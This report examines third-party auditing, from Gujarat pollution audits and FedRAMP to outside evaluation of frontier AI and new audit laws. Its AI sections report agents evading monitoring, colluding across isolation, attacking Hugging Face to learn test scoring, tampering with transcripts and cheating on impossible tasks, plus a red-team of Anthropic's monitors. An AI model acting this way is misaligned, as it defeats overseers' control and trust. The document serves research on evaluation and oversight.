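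That is useful to an office that sends a vendor its applicants' bank details, but a tool with excellent access controls can still reject applicants who qualify. Processing integrity mainly concerns whether a system processes data completely and as its operators intended, and a language model can do that and still give a bad answer. The vendor may also exclude its suppliers' controls from the report. If another company runs the language model, the office may need that company's report as well.

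### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Certifiers and accountants have reason to be strict because they have reputations to protect, but they also want the client to hire them again. The best evidence on how auditors behave when these motives conflict comes from a two-year experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013).

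Since 1996, Gujarat had required a yearly audit of plants with high pollution potential. The plants hired and paid auditors, who visited three times a year and sent their report to the plant and the state regulator. The rules already included safeguards against cheating. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. The regulator could disqualify auditors for inaccurate reports.

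Even so, plants that reported paying for an audit paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, would have cost roughly 40,000 rupees. Many auditors evidently skipped some of the measurements.

The researchers worked with the regulator to randomly assign 473 plants to the existing system or a reformed one.

| | Existing system | Reformed system |
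|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, about 24,000 rupees on average | A central fund, 45,000 rupees on average |
| Re-checks | A sample at the end of year two, without the auditors' knowledge | 20% of readings, on unannounced visits |
| Pay for accuracy | None | In year two only |
| False reports that a reading met the standard | 29% | About 6% |
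| Pollution | | 0.21 standard deviations lower |

Engineering colleges did the re-checks, measuring the same pollutants at the same places, typically about ten days after the auditor. In year two, auditors earned more if their readings were closer to the colleges'. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the existing system, many false readings fell just below the legal limit, where they were probably less likely to arouse suspicion than a spotless result. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully at the plants where the reform applied, so the reform didn't simply attract more honest firms.

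The plants then polluted less, according to measurements the researchers took themselves about six months after the last audits. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. This is much stronger evidence than anything available on AI audits, because it measures how changing auditors' incentives affected the harm the audits were meant to reduce.

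The experiment can't show which part of the reform mattered most, because Duflo and colleagues introduced the parts together. They argue that the parts depend on one another. Without re-checks, a plant could bribe its assigned auditor, and without random assignment, auditors would still win business by being known as lenient. Under both systems, about 30 per cent of the plants filed no audit in a typical year, so the figures on false reporting don't cover them.

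### What carries over to AI

The conflict of interest is the part of the Gujarat case that applies most directly to AI audits. New York's employers choose and pay their bias auditors, with fewer safeguards than Gujarat had before the experiment. The 29 per cent rate of false reports may not apply to AI audits, since AI auditors may have more to lose from a scandal or may find it easier to be vague than to lie. But the experiment is good evidence that qualifications, rotation and the threat of disqualification aren't enough by themselves.

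The re-checks are harder to copy for AI, because Gujarat had a legal limit for each pollutant and a standard way to measure it. But some AI results are just as easy to repeat, or easier. If an auditor saved the 1,570 applications per group that it sent to the housing office's tool, a second auditor could send them to the same version of the tool. The approval rates should be nearly identical, whereas the water leaving a factory changes from day to day.

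Many other claims about AI have no agreed measurement. If two auditors had tested the sepsis model, one using Epic's definition of sepsis and the other using Michigan's, a bonus for accuracy would have gone to whichever auditor shared the re-checker's definition. Re-checking a claim that a chatbot is safe for teenagers, or that a company manages its AI risks well, provides a second opinion but no true value to compare with the first.

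The regulator in Gujarat could also cut off a plant's electricity or order it to close. An employer in New York can ignore a bad result from a bias audit, so a more truthful audit there might have no such effect.

Plants in both groups also knew when the auditor was coming and could switch on their pollution controls for the day. An AI vendor could similarly prepare a special version of its product for an audit. An auditor could guard against this by sending some test cases through an ordinary customer's account.

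### FedRAMP and Microsoft's government cloud

The US federal government also relies on assessors whom vendors pay. Its FedRAMP programme, part of the General Services Administration (GSA), reviews the security of cloud services, meaning software and storage that agencies use over the internet, including AI tools. The Obama administration created FedRAMP to support a 2011 policy of moving agencies to the cloud, and intended one review to serve every agency.

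Under the route that many agencies took, a vendor first hired a FedRAMP-approved firm to assess its service against federal security standards. An agency that wanted the service then did its own review and, if satisfied, could start using it. FedRAMP listed the service on its public marketplace as "in process" and reviewed the evidence itself. Once FedRAMP authorised the service, other agencies could rely on the same evidence.

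In March 2026 the investigative newsroom ProPublica described how this worked for GCC High, a version of Microsoft's Office 365 for sensitive government data. An assessor and the Justice Department had both reviewed it by early 2020. FedRAMP's staff then asked for diagrams showing where the service encrypts data as it moves between servers. After three years, 480 hours of review and 18 technical sessions, they still didn't have the detail they wanted, and the programme's interim director ended the review in October 2023.

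A new director restarted it in 2024. The new team reviewed only two of the many services in GCC High, and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP authorised it anyway on 26 December 2024, with conditions and a warning to agencies about unknown risks. The reason given in the team's summary was that a refusal would affect the agencies already using the product.

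Two assessment firms, Coalfire and later Kratos, had worked for Microsoft on GCC High. A former FedRAMP reviewer told ProPublica that both firms had privately admitted they couldn't get enough information from Microsoft for a proper assessment. FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to share such doubts in confidence, because it knew they might not want to include them in an official report on a client. If the reviewer's account is right, the firms' written reports to the government differed from what they said privately.

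Kratos "absolutely refutes" that it would approve a product it couldn't fully vet, and says Microsoft supplied all the required diagrams. FedRAMP had put the firm on a corrective action plan, which can lead to a firm losing its accreditation. Kratos disagreed with the decision but gave some of its assessors more training. Coalfire didn't answer ProPublica's questions.

Microsoft says it provided comprehensive documentation, that no standard existed for the diagrams, and that it has met the conditions of the authorisation. It also says FedRAMP never told it about the 2024 team's findings. GSA says the payment system "does not create an inherent conflict of interest" for auditors who meet professional standards, and that assessors should report problems formally so the vendor can fix them.

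John Bergin, who represented Microsoft in the talks, argued that because FedRAMP approves the assessors, it should either accept their answers or take its complaints to them. He has a point, since there is little reason to make vendors pay for an assessment that the government then repeats. But an accreditor judges a firm's general competence and can't vouch for every report the firm will write.

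Vendor payment was only part of the problem. An assessor paid by the government would also have lacked the diagrams, although it could have reported this without risking its fee. Agencies could also adopt the product during the review, and by 2024 so many depended on it that FedRAMP's staff felt unable to reject it.

Federal audits have found weaknesses beyond this case. Around 2020 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that some agencies' reviews of cloud services were poor. FedRAMP had authorised many of these services despite missing details. *GAO Offers Recommendations to Strengthen Federal Cloud Security Practices* (Edwards, 2026) reports that GAO has also told the State Department, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the Small Business Administration to fully implement continuous monitoring and incident response for their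 cloud services.

In March 2026 FedRAMP was issuing authorisations at a record pace, with about two dozen employees and an annual budget of $10 million, its lowest in a decade. *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* (Will, 2026) reported in November that Perplexity, an AI search company, had become the first company to complete the whole of FedRAMP's faster process at a level close to the old "moderate" one. The certification covers the security of Perplexity's service, so an agency would need other evidence that the service's answers are right. Although agencies often lack the staff to judge a service's security themselves, GSA now says that FedRAMP's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to give agencies the information to decide.

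### Britain's plan for the assurance market

The British government wants a bigger and better market for third-party checks on AI systems. The technology ministry's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (DSIT, 2025) counts more than 524 companies in the UK's AI assurance market, but independent third-party firms are a relatively small part of it.

The roadmap lists four weaknesses. Customers can't easily judge the quality of what they are buying, and none of the existing certificates of skill in AI assurance come from UKAS-accredited organisations. Firms struggle to find staff who combine technical, legal and governance knowledge. Clients withhold information such as training data, sometimes for commercial reasons and sometimes because they don't know what an auditor needs. Developers and assurance firms have few places to do research together, so methods may not keep up with the technology.

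To raise quality, DSIT considered certifying individual professionals, certifying particular processes such as bias audits, and accrediting whole firms. It decided to start with professionals, because standards for the processes are still immature and a certificate could lead people to think that experts agree when they don't. It promised an £11 million innovation fund and a consortium that would write a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework and a map of the information auditors need. It left certification of AI products out of scope.

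None of the four weaknesses concerns who pays the auditor. Training and ethics may help, but Gujarat's auditors were also qualified, and many still filed false reports. The code could still cover who pays, since BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* lists independence among its aims. BCS, the chartered institute for computing, leads the consortium.

Progress has been slow. The government announced the consortium in June 2026, nine months after the roadmap. Its members include UKAS and BSI, which have a commercial interest in more certification, and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which doesn't. By September the code, the framework and the map were still in development, according to *One year on* (2026) by techUK, a trade association for technology companies. The innovation fund was supposed to open for applications in the spring, but in September techUK was still writing about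 what the fund should prioritise "as it opens".

The government has funded work on measurement. DSIT's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), a contract notice, records a four-year contract worth £10.5 million before tax, awarded without competition to the National Physical Laboratory (NPL). NPL calls the centre a cornerstone of the innovation fund, so it is unclear how much of the £11 million remains for anyone else. The centre officially launched in November. It may eventually do more for honest auditing than the code of ethics, because nobody can re-check an auditor's result without an agreed way to measure it.

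In *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure*, a paper for techUK, Buckley (2026) describes delivery of the roadmap as "well underway" and recommends that buyers of AI for energy, water and similar services reuse assurance evidence to save money. FedRAMP had the same aim. The risk, as GCC High shows, is that every buyer who relies on a weak review inherits its mistakes. The Ada Lovelace Institute found limited evidence that current approaches to AI assurance are effective, according to Think Digital Partners' *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance* (2026).

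### What each remedy would cost

Reformers have several ways to make an auditor less dependent on the company it audits, and all of them have drawbacks.

| Remedy | What it changes | Cost or drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | The vendor can't pick a lenient auditor | The auditor may not know the field, and the draw needs several qualified firms |
| Pooled fees | The auditor's pay doesn't depend on the result | Someone has to collect the money and set a fair fee; in Gujarat the average fee nearly doubled |
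| Re-audits | False reports become risky | If a re-audit costs as much as an audit, re-checking one in five adds 20% to the bill |
| Liability | Auditors and vendors can lose money or face charges for deception | Court cases are slow, and auditors may buy insurance, charge more and write vaguer reports |
| Accreditation | Incompetent firms can't enter the market | Fees and delays fall hardest on small firms, and a competent firm can still be lenient |
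| Publication | Buyers and researchers can spot weak audits | Vendors may reveal less to the auditor, or drop an audit that is going badly |

The penalty needed to deter a false report depends on how likely a re-audit is to expose it. Suppose an auditor expects to keep £20,000 of business by overlooking a fault. A regulator re-checks one report in five and exposes nine in ten of the false reports it re-checks. The auditor's chance of exposure is 0.2 × 0.9, or 18 per cent, so the penalty has to exceed about £111,000 for the expected loss to outweigh the £20,000 gain.

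If the property is harder to measure, the re-check might expose only half of the false reports, and the penalty would have to exceed £200,000. The re-check might also wrongly contradict 5 per cent of honest reports. An honest auditor would then have a 1 per cent chance of paying £200,000, an average of £2,000 per audit, which it would probably add to its fee.

Liability depends even more on proof. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced charges against a former Accenture employee, alleging that she misled agencies about a cloud platform's security and told others to hide its true state from assessors during demonstrations. She has pleaded not guilty. Accenture, which prosecutors haven't charged, says it brought the matter to the government. A case like this may deter outright lies, but an assessor that didn't press a client for a missing diagram would be much harder to prosecute.

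Buyers could also pay the auditor themselves. Duflo and colleagues cite research on two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rates and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. But each buyer would prefer to let the others pay and then read the result.

Reforms that go this far are rare. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, the US Congress created a body to oversee the auditors of public companies, but it didn't force companies to change auditors regularly, although three former heads of the financial regulator supported the idea. Companies still chose and paid their auditors. As of 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no reform in force anywhere that fundamentally changed third-party auditors' incentives.

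A group of buyers could assign auditors by lottery, which a single city or hospital can't do. The GovAI Coalition, for example, could charge each vendor a fee, draw an auditor at random from an approved list, send the report to the vendor and the members at the same time, and re-check one audit in five. The coalition should start with claims that a second auditor can repeat, such as error rates and approval gaps. If an audit and a re-check each cost $20,000, the scheme would cost $1.2 million a year for 50 products, or $24,000 per product. A small vendor with two customers might leave the market rather than pay that, so the coalition would probably have to base the fee on sales.

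## Outside evaluators at frontier AI companies

Frontier developers have also let outsiders check their systems. Money is less of a problem here than it was in Gujarat, because METR, one of the main evaluators, doesn't take payment from the companies it assesses. Access is a bigger problem, because the developer usually sets the terms of access.

### The usual arrangement

Only a few organisations do this work. METR tests how well models can carry out long tasks, such as AI research, on their own. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, and SecureBio tests whether models could help someone misuse biology. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models for their governments. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science,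 offers outside evaluators shared guidance on behalf of nine countries and the European Union. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are frontier developers, acknowledges in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that few outside organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments.

Evaluators typically get access to a model shortly before its release. They send it tasks and read its answers, and sometimes the reasoning it writes out before answering (its chain of thought). *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that evaluators get days rather than weeks. Apollo and the UK institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which leaves little time to fix a faulty test and run it again.

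Developers can also refuse outside evaluation. In September 2026, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the UK institute, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines whether AI agents inside a developer could set themselves up to run without permission or oversight. METR had better access than evaluators have in most evaluations. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models, read the models' chains of thought and review confidential evidence, and they answered a detailed questionnaire. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March. METR found that on hard tasks, agents often violated constraints and acted deceptively, although their judgement was significantly worse than that of human experts.

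METR gave each company a private report. The companies could approve which confidential evidence METR published but had no editorial control, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. METR said it marked every redaction important to its conclusions. It also removed some supporting context without marking each omission, so readers have to trust its judgement about what was important. The public report came out in May, two months after the assessment ended, and the companies may have been using newer models by then.

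### What an outside assessment is for

The Frontier Model Forum describes three functions of outside assessment: confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

In a confirmation, the assessor checks the developer's own work. It might rerun the developer's tests or ask whether they measure the right thing, since a quiz on dangerous germs may only test textbook microbiology. It might also check whether the developer's conclusion follows from its evidence. METR did this in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's less capable models posed very little risk of catastrophe from automated research and development. METR read the report and confidential material, and concluded that the report didn't adequately support this claim, though the risk could still be very low. METR expected Anthropic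 to revise the public report, and promised another review if the revisions materially affected its opinion.

A reviewer who reads documents learns how a developer intends its safeguards to work, which may differ from how they work in practice. Repeating the developer's tests has limits too, because a model can answer the same question differently each time and the developer may not want to share its exact method.

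Assessors test robustness by using their own methods or by attacking the safeguards as a criminal might. A conclusion that several teams reach by different methods is better supported than one team's result. But the outcome depends heavily on the testers' skill, so safeguards that withstand their attacks may still fail against a more skilled attacker.

Supplementation means lending the developer expertise it lacks. For example, a biosecurity specialist might help it design a test for weapons knowledge. This may do more for safety than many audits, but it is still a first-party check. A customer who reads that a company "worked with external experts" should find out whether those experts judged the company's work or contributed to it.

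### Three levels of access

In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed three levels for describing what evaluators get.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about the model | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model that poses little risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step change in capability, or a release that depends on the result |

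The information given to evaluators could include the training data, the developer's own test results and details of its safeguards. Evaluators may get no access before release, less than a week, or more than 20 working days.

These levels would make evaluations easier to compare, but real arrangements don't always fit them. For a review that METR (2025) published in October, Anthropic shared an unredacted risk report and an internal review of it, answered written questions and let METR interview key employees. METR could learn a great deal from this without seeing the model's weights. The levels also cover only access to a model, but some risks depend on how the developer uses it, including which systems its agents can reach and whether anyone monitors those agents.

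### Three weeks at Anthropic

Embedded assessments are meant to cover those risks. In these, independent evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually in its offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI.

In the Anthropic assessment, David Rein of METR spent three weeks trying to defeat part of the monitoring and security around the company's internal AI agents. Anthropic gave him substantial access, and its staff answered his questions. According to METR's *Red-Teaming Anthropic's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), he found several new weaknesses, none of which severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's published report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic has fixed some of them, one within a day of its discovery.

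Rein expected the monitoring to catch at least some attacks by a badly misaligned model (one with aims its developer didn't intend), probably within days or weeks. He didn't expect it to catch them all. Much of his confidence came from the models having little information about how the monitoring worked.

He gave the models 32 ideas for getting round Anthropic's controls, half good and half bad, to test whether they could tell which were which. The best model sorted about 19 (59 per cent) correctly, and random guessing would do at least that well about one time in five. A human researcher got about 90 per cent right on 12 of the ideas. This is reassuring about the models of March 2026, but it also means the safeguards could become less effective as models improve, even if nobody changes them.

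An evaluator with access only to a model's interface could have given it the same quiz, but couldn't have checked whether Anthropic's monitors worked on the company's own systems. METR notes that many of the weaknesses would be hard to guess without specific technical knowledge of those systems.

The assessment was still small. One person examined part of the monitoring once, and a follow-up was only tentatively planned. Anthropic received the 26-page report, some METR staff saw a redacted version, and METR published more detailed findings in May. Charnock and colleagues point out that METR's public account describes no formal procedure for escalating a problem that Anthropic refused to fix.

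### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, then spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents had done and why. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) discloses that METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI.

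The investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored, rather than stealing the answers. About 95 per cent of the attacking agents were copies of an unreleased research model, and most or all of the others were GPT-5.6 Sol.

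METR had published a summary of its pre-release evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, less than two weeks before the incident began. Pre-release tests of a single model aren't designed to show how hundreds of agents will behave together on a developer's network. To reconstruct how the agents behaved in the incident, the investigators needed OpenAI's records of what they wrote and did.

OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. They had planned to stay two days, but when they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice and eventually supplied about 1,300 transcripts. To check that this set was nearly complete, they picked 100 messages at random and looked in the set for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in the set accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages.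 Without a check like this, an evaluator can't know what is missing from a developer's first batch of evidence.

The investigators also couldn't query the research model, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and closed to its own researchers too. They could request records from OpenAI but couldn't retrieve them directly from its systems. At least 7 per cent of the transcripts contained small-scale tampering by the agents, and the investigators couldn't rule out subtler changes.

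The investigators also had far too much to read. Three people working for six days would each have had to read about 72 transcripts a day, many of them millions of words long. They gave most of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. The copies made mistakes that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. METR saw no sign that the copies had lied but wasn't confident it would have noticed.

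OpenAI also limited the questions the investigation could cover. The agreed period ended on 13 July, before the agents broke into OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI also excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards, its plans for fixing them, and how training had produced the behaviour. METR thinks a full investigation would have to cover the causes in training and could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

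OpenAI drew on the investigation for its own report, but METR didn't see that report before publication or check its claims. The investigation is therefore good evidence about what the agents did, but weak evidence about whether OpenAI has dealt with the problem.

### What the chief executives have promised

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since committed the company to hosting an outside review team with continuing access. According to Charnock and colleagues, the team would get desks, company laptops and permissions similar to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Under Amodei's proposal, Anthropic could redact commercially sensitive, security-sensitive, legally privileged or third-party confidential material, but it couldn't remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised independent evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI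 and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed only general support.

On 9 September Anthropic said it would give "wide-ranging access" to the organisation that had reviewed the OpenAI incident, Semafor reported. By early December, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published findings from a permanent team. A team that started work in September and reported every three months would only now be finishing its first report, so it is too soon to call this a broken promise.

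Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least quarterly. They want serious problems to go to a named senior employee and then, if necessary, to the board. Other industries already have permanent inspectors. The US nuclear regulator stations at least two at each power plant, and the main US bank regulator keeps staff at banks with more than $500 billion in assets. But those inspectors work for the government, so a bank can't end the arrangement because it dislikes a report.

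### How independent an invited evaluator can be

METR's account of the OpenAI investigation is unusually open about the pressure on outside evaluators. The investigators knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next incident. This influenced their decisions about drafting and redactions, but they stand by their substantive conclusions.

OpenAI could redact anything confidential except the broad scope and terms of the work. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, down from more than 100 in the private report. METR says that, apart from this limit and the redactions noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. One of the noted redactions concerns how OpenAI trained and used the research model. Outsiders would need that information to understand why the agents behaved as they did.

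A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* criticized OpenAI for demanding such restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted evaluators to have the access and editorial independence of the US agency that investigates plane crashes. That is a fair standard for a serious incident, but a voluntary evaluator can't demand it. METR had to choose between these terms and no investigation, and the public knows much more because METR accepted them.

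Evaluators also depend on what employees will tell them. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation had found the researchers broke its policies on handling sensitive information, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

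The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what OpenAI had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Outsiders can't settle the dispute without seeing the messages and the policies. A company is entitled to protect its secrets even from people with good motives, and employees who talk to evaluators as part of their job need to know what is allowed. Even if OpenAI was right, its staff may now say less to evaluators. The Hugging Face investigators had spoken in some depth to nine OpenAI researchers, and found it helpful that many were forthcoming. Charnock and colleagues had warned in September that employees might censor themselves around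 evaluators or move sensitive discussions elsewhere. Developers could reduce this risk by agreeing in writing, before an assessment begins, what employees may share and with whom.

### Why developers limit access

Security is the most serious reason for limiting evaluators' access. Someone who steals an evaluator's password might be able to misuse an unreleased model or, with deeper access, take its weights. Evaluators can also make mistakes. In 2026, a configuration problem in an outside company's test environment let Anthropic's models reach the internet. Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of its unreleased models and later resumed them, according to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*.

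Charnock and colleagues argue that working on site makes deep access safer, because evaluators can use company laptops in supervised rooms and don't have to send passwords over the internet. The argument is convincing for theft of passwords and weights, but working on site wouldn't necessarily prevent a badly configured test. OpenAI found that this can happen inside a company too.

Trade secrets are harder to protect when evaluators work on site, because they may overhear conversations or learn how engineers solve problems. Developers could escort evaluators, check their notes and make them wait before joining a competitor. Some senior US bank examiners must wait a year before working for a bank they have supervised. A developer's own engineers can often move straight to a rival, so they may pose more of a risk than an evaluator with a waiting period.

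The staff time needed to host evaluators is a smaller objection. Companies have to vet the evaluators, set up their accounts and answer their questions, but they already do much of this for every new employee. Standard contracts and a single contact person would reduce the work. Evaluation organizations may be shorter of staff than the companies are, since anyone who spends months inside one company can't test another company's models during that time.

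Developers also worry about what an evaluator might find. A court may order a company to hand over an outside report, as happened to Capital One after a data breach. As long as assessments are voluntary, a company that invites evaluators takes this risk and a more secretive competitor avoids it. One proposal is an exit clause, which would let a developer block publication of the findings as long as the public learned that the assessment took place. This might persuade more companies to take part, but customers would mostly see the reports that developers were happy to release. Charnock and colleagues instead recommend narrow redaction rights, and accept that developers will largely have to tolerate the risk of embarrassment.

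### What a customer can infer

A customer should first check which model the evaluators tested, when, with what access, and who could remove material from the report. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry department (ISED), recommends disclosing enough for readers to judge an evaluation's quality and limits, and for other evaluators to repeat it where feasible. If a report leaves out the evaluators' access or the time they were allowed, a customer can't tell whether they found no problems because there were none or because they had too little access or time to find them.

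Most of these evaluations concern severe risks, such as help with weapons or agents that escape control. The imaginary housing office would learn almost nothing from them about whether its tool wrongly refuses applicants. The tool also combines a model with the vendor's instructions and filters, which METR or Apollo would not have seen.

The findings matter more to a buyer that lets an AI agent run code or change records. Many of the agents in the Hugging Face incident had mistakenly been given tasks they couldn't complete as instructed, and they looked for ways to cheat. A buyer could include a few impossible tasks in its own trial and see whether the agent reports that it can't do them.

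The absence of a bad report is weak evidence that a model is safe, because developers may be more willing to invite evaluators when they expect good results. A published criticism, like METR's review of Anthropic's risk report, is a better sign that the evaluator was free to disagree. It would be a mistake to avoid Anthropic's models just because of that review and choose a competitor that no outsider has examined.

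## Laws and proposals to require independent audits of frontier developers

Frontier developers can refuse outside evaluations or set their terms. Illinois has passed a law that will limit this discretion starting in 2028, and a bill in Congress would limit it further. Both measures require audits, but an audit can range from three weeks of queries to years of monitoring.

### Four levels of assurance

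In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can support.

At AAL-1, "limited assurance", auditors spend a few weeks or months on one system. They can query several versions of it, read its chain of thought and turn off some safety filters. They also see some internal documents and interview a few key staff, but mostly rely on what the company tells them. They can find dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests, but would probably miss those that only skilled testers can elicit, as well as systems the company didn't mention and staff who ignore the written policy.

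AAL-2, "moderate assurance", takes months or longer and covers the company's wider practices as well as one or more systems. Auditors get grey-box access, can remove all safeguards, and interview staff in several departments. They rerun some of the company's tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. This can expose carelessness and cherry-picked results. The auditors still assume that the company isn't deceiving them and that their samples are representative.

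An AAL-3 audit ("high assurance") lasts for years. Auditors have white-box access to every model, may examine any decision, and track the company's computing power to detect large undeclared training runs. Someone other than the company has to pay the auditors. They would catch most concealment, but might miss a company's tampering with the monitoring.

At AAL-4 ("very high assurance"), auditing is continuous, and auditors assume the company may be trying to cheat. Several independent teams make unannounced inspections and test hardware for tampering. Brundage and colleagues compare this to verifying an arms control treaty, and think it might one day support an agreement between the US and China.

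The paper's cost estimates are very rough: $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the top two levels. It recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It rates the best practice at the time as AAL-1. Later embedded assessments don't fit the scale neatly. METR's assessment at Anthropic went deeper than AAL-1 on one part of the company's monitoring, but lasted only three weeks.

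The higher levels cover whole companies because an audit of one system can miss risks elsewhere in the company. For example, a company's public chatbot may have good safeguards while its staff use an internal version with few. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an unreleased model, which an audit of OpenAI's public products wouldn't have covered.

### What three legal texts require

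On 6 July 2026, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. A large developer must publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risks, follow it, and hire an auditor each year to check that it does. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties start a year later (DWT, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

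The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a federal bill numbered H.R. 9925, would require large developers to have a yearly compliance audit much like the one in Illinois. The very largest would also have to hire an "independent verification organization", licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether their precautions are adequate.

Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsor the bill. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records its introduction and referral to two committees on 23 July, and no later action. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor. If Congress doesn't pass the FRONTIER Act before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

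The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Appendix 3.5 of its safety chapter commits signatories to have qualified outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, in addition to their own tests. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if it searched for a qualified evaluator without finding one. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, and Meta refused. The AI Act set August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could fine developers of general-purpose models.

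| | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | FRONTIER Act, adequacy assessment | EU Code, Appendix 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which developers it covers | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI | Those that signed, for models that pose systemic risk |
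| Who may do the check | A competent third party; neither side may have a financial interest in the other | The same | An organisation with a federal licence | Independent evaluators with relevant expertise |
| Who chooses and pays | The developer; pay can't depend on the result | The same | The developer chooses a licensed organisation; regulations would cover conflicts of interest | The developer appoints the evaluators |
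| Guaranteed access | All materials reasonably necessary | Necessary materials, records, staff and systems | The same, without redactions | Adequate access, information and time |
| What the developer publishes | A summary and a redacted report, within 30 days | The same | The same, at least every six months | At most a summary, where managing the risk requires it |
| What can follow a bad finding | A fine of up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, then up to $3 million | A fine of up to $1 million a day for each violation | Recommended corrections, and an emergency order if a catastrophe is imminent | The developer must take it into account; the Commission can fine breaches of the AI Act |
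| Status in December 2026 | Signed; audits start in 2028 | Not law | Not law | In operation for those that signed |

Both American texts apply only to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, whereas the AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵.

The Illinois law guarantees auditors access to "materials", while the federal bill would also give them access to staff and systems. An auditor could apparently satisfy the Illinois law by reading documents without querying a model, which is less than AAL-1 involves. Documents can show that a company has a rule against releasing untested models, but staff are more likely to know whether anyone follows it.

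In Illinois, the developer has to give the state only a redacted copy of the report, while the federal bill would give the Commerce Department the full text.

### Compliance audits and safety audits

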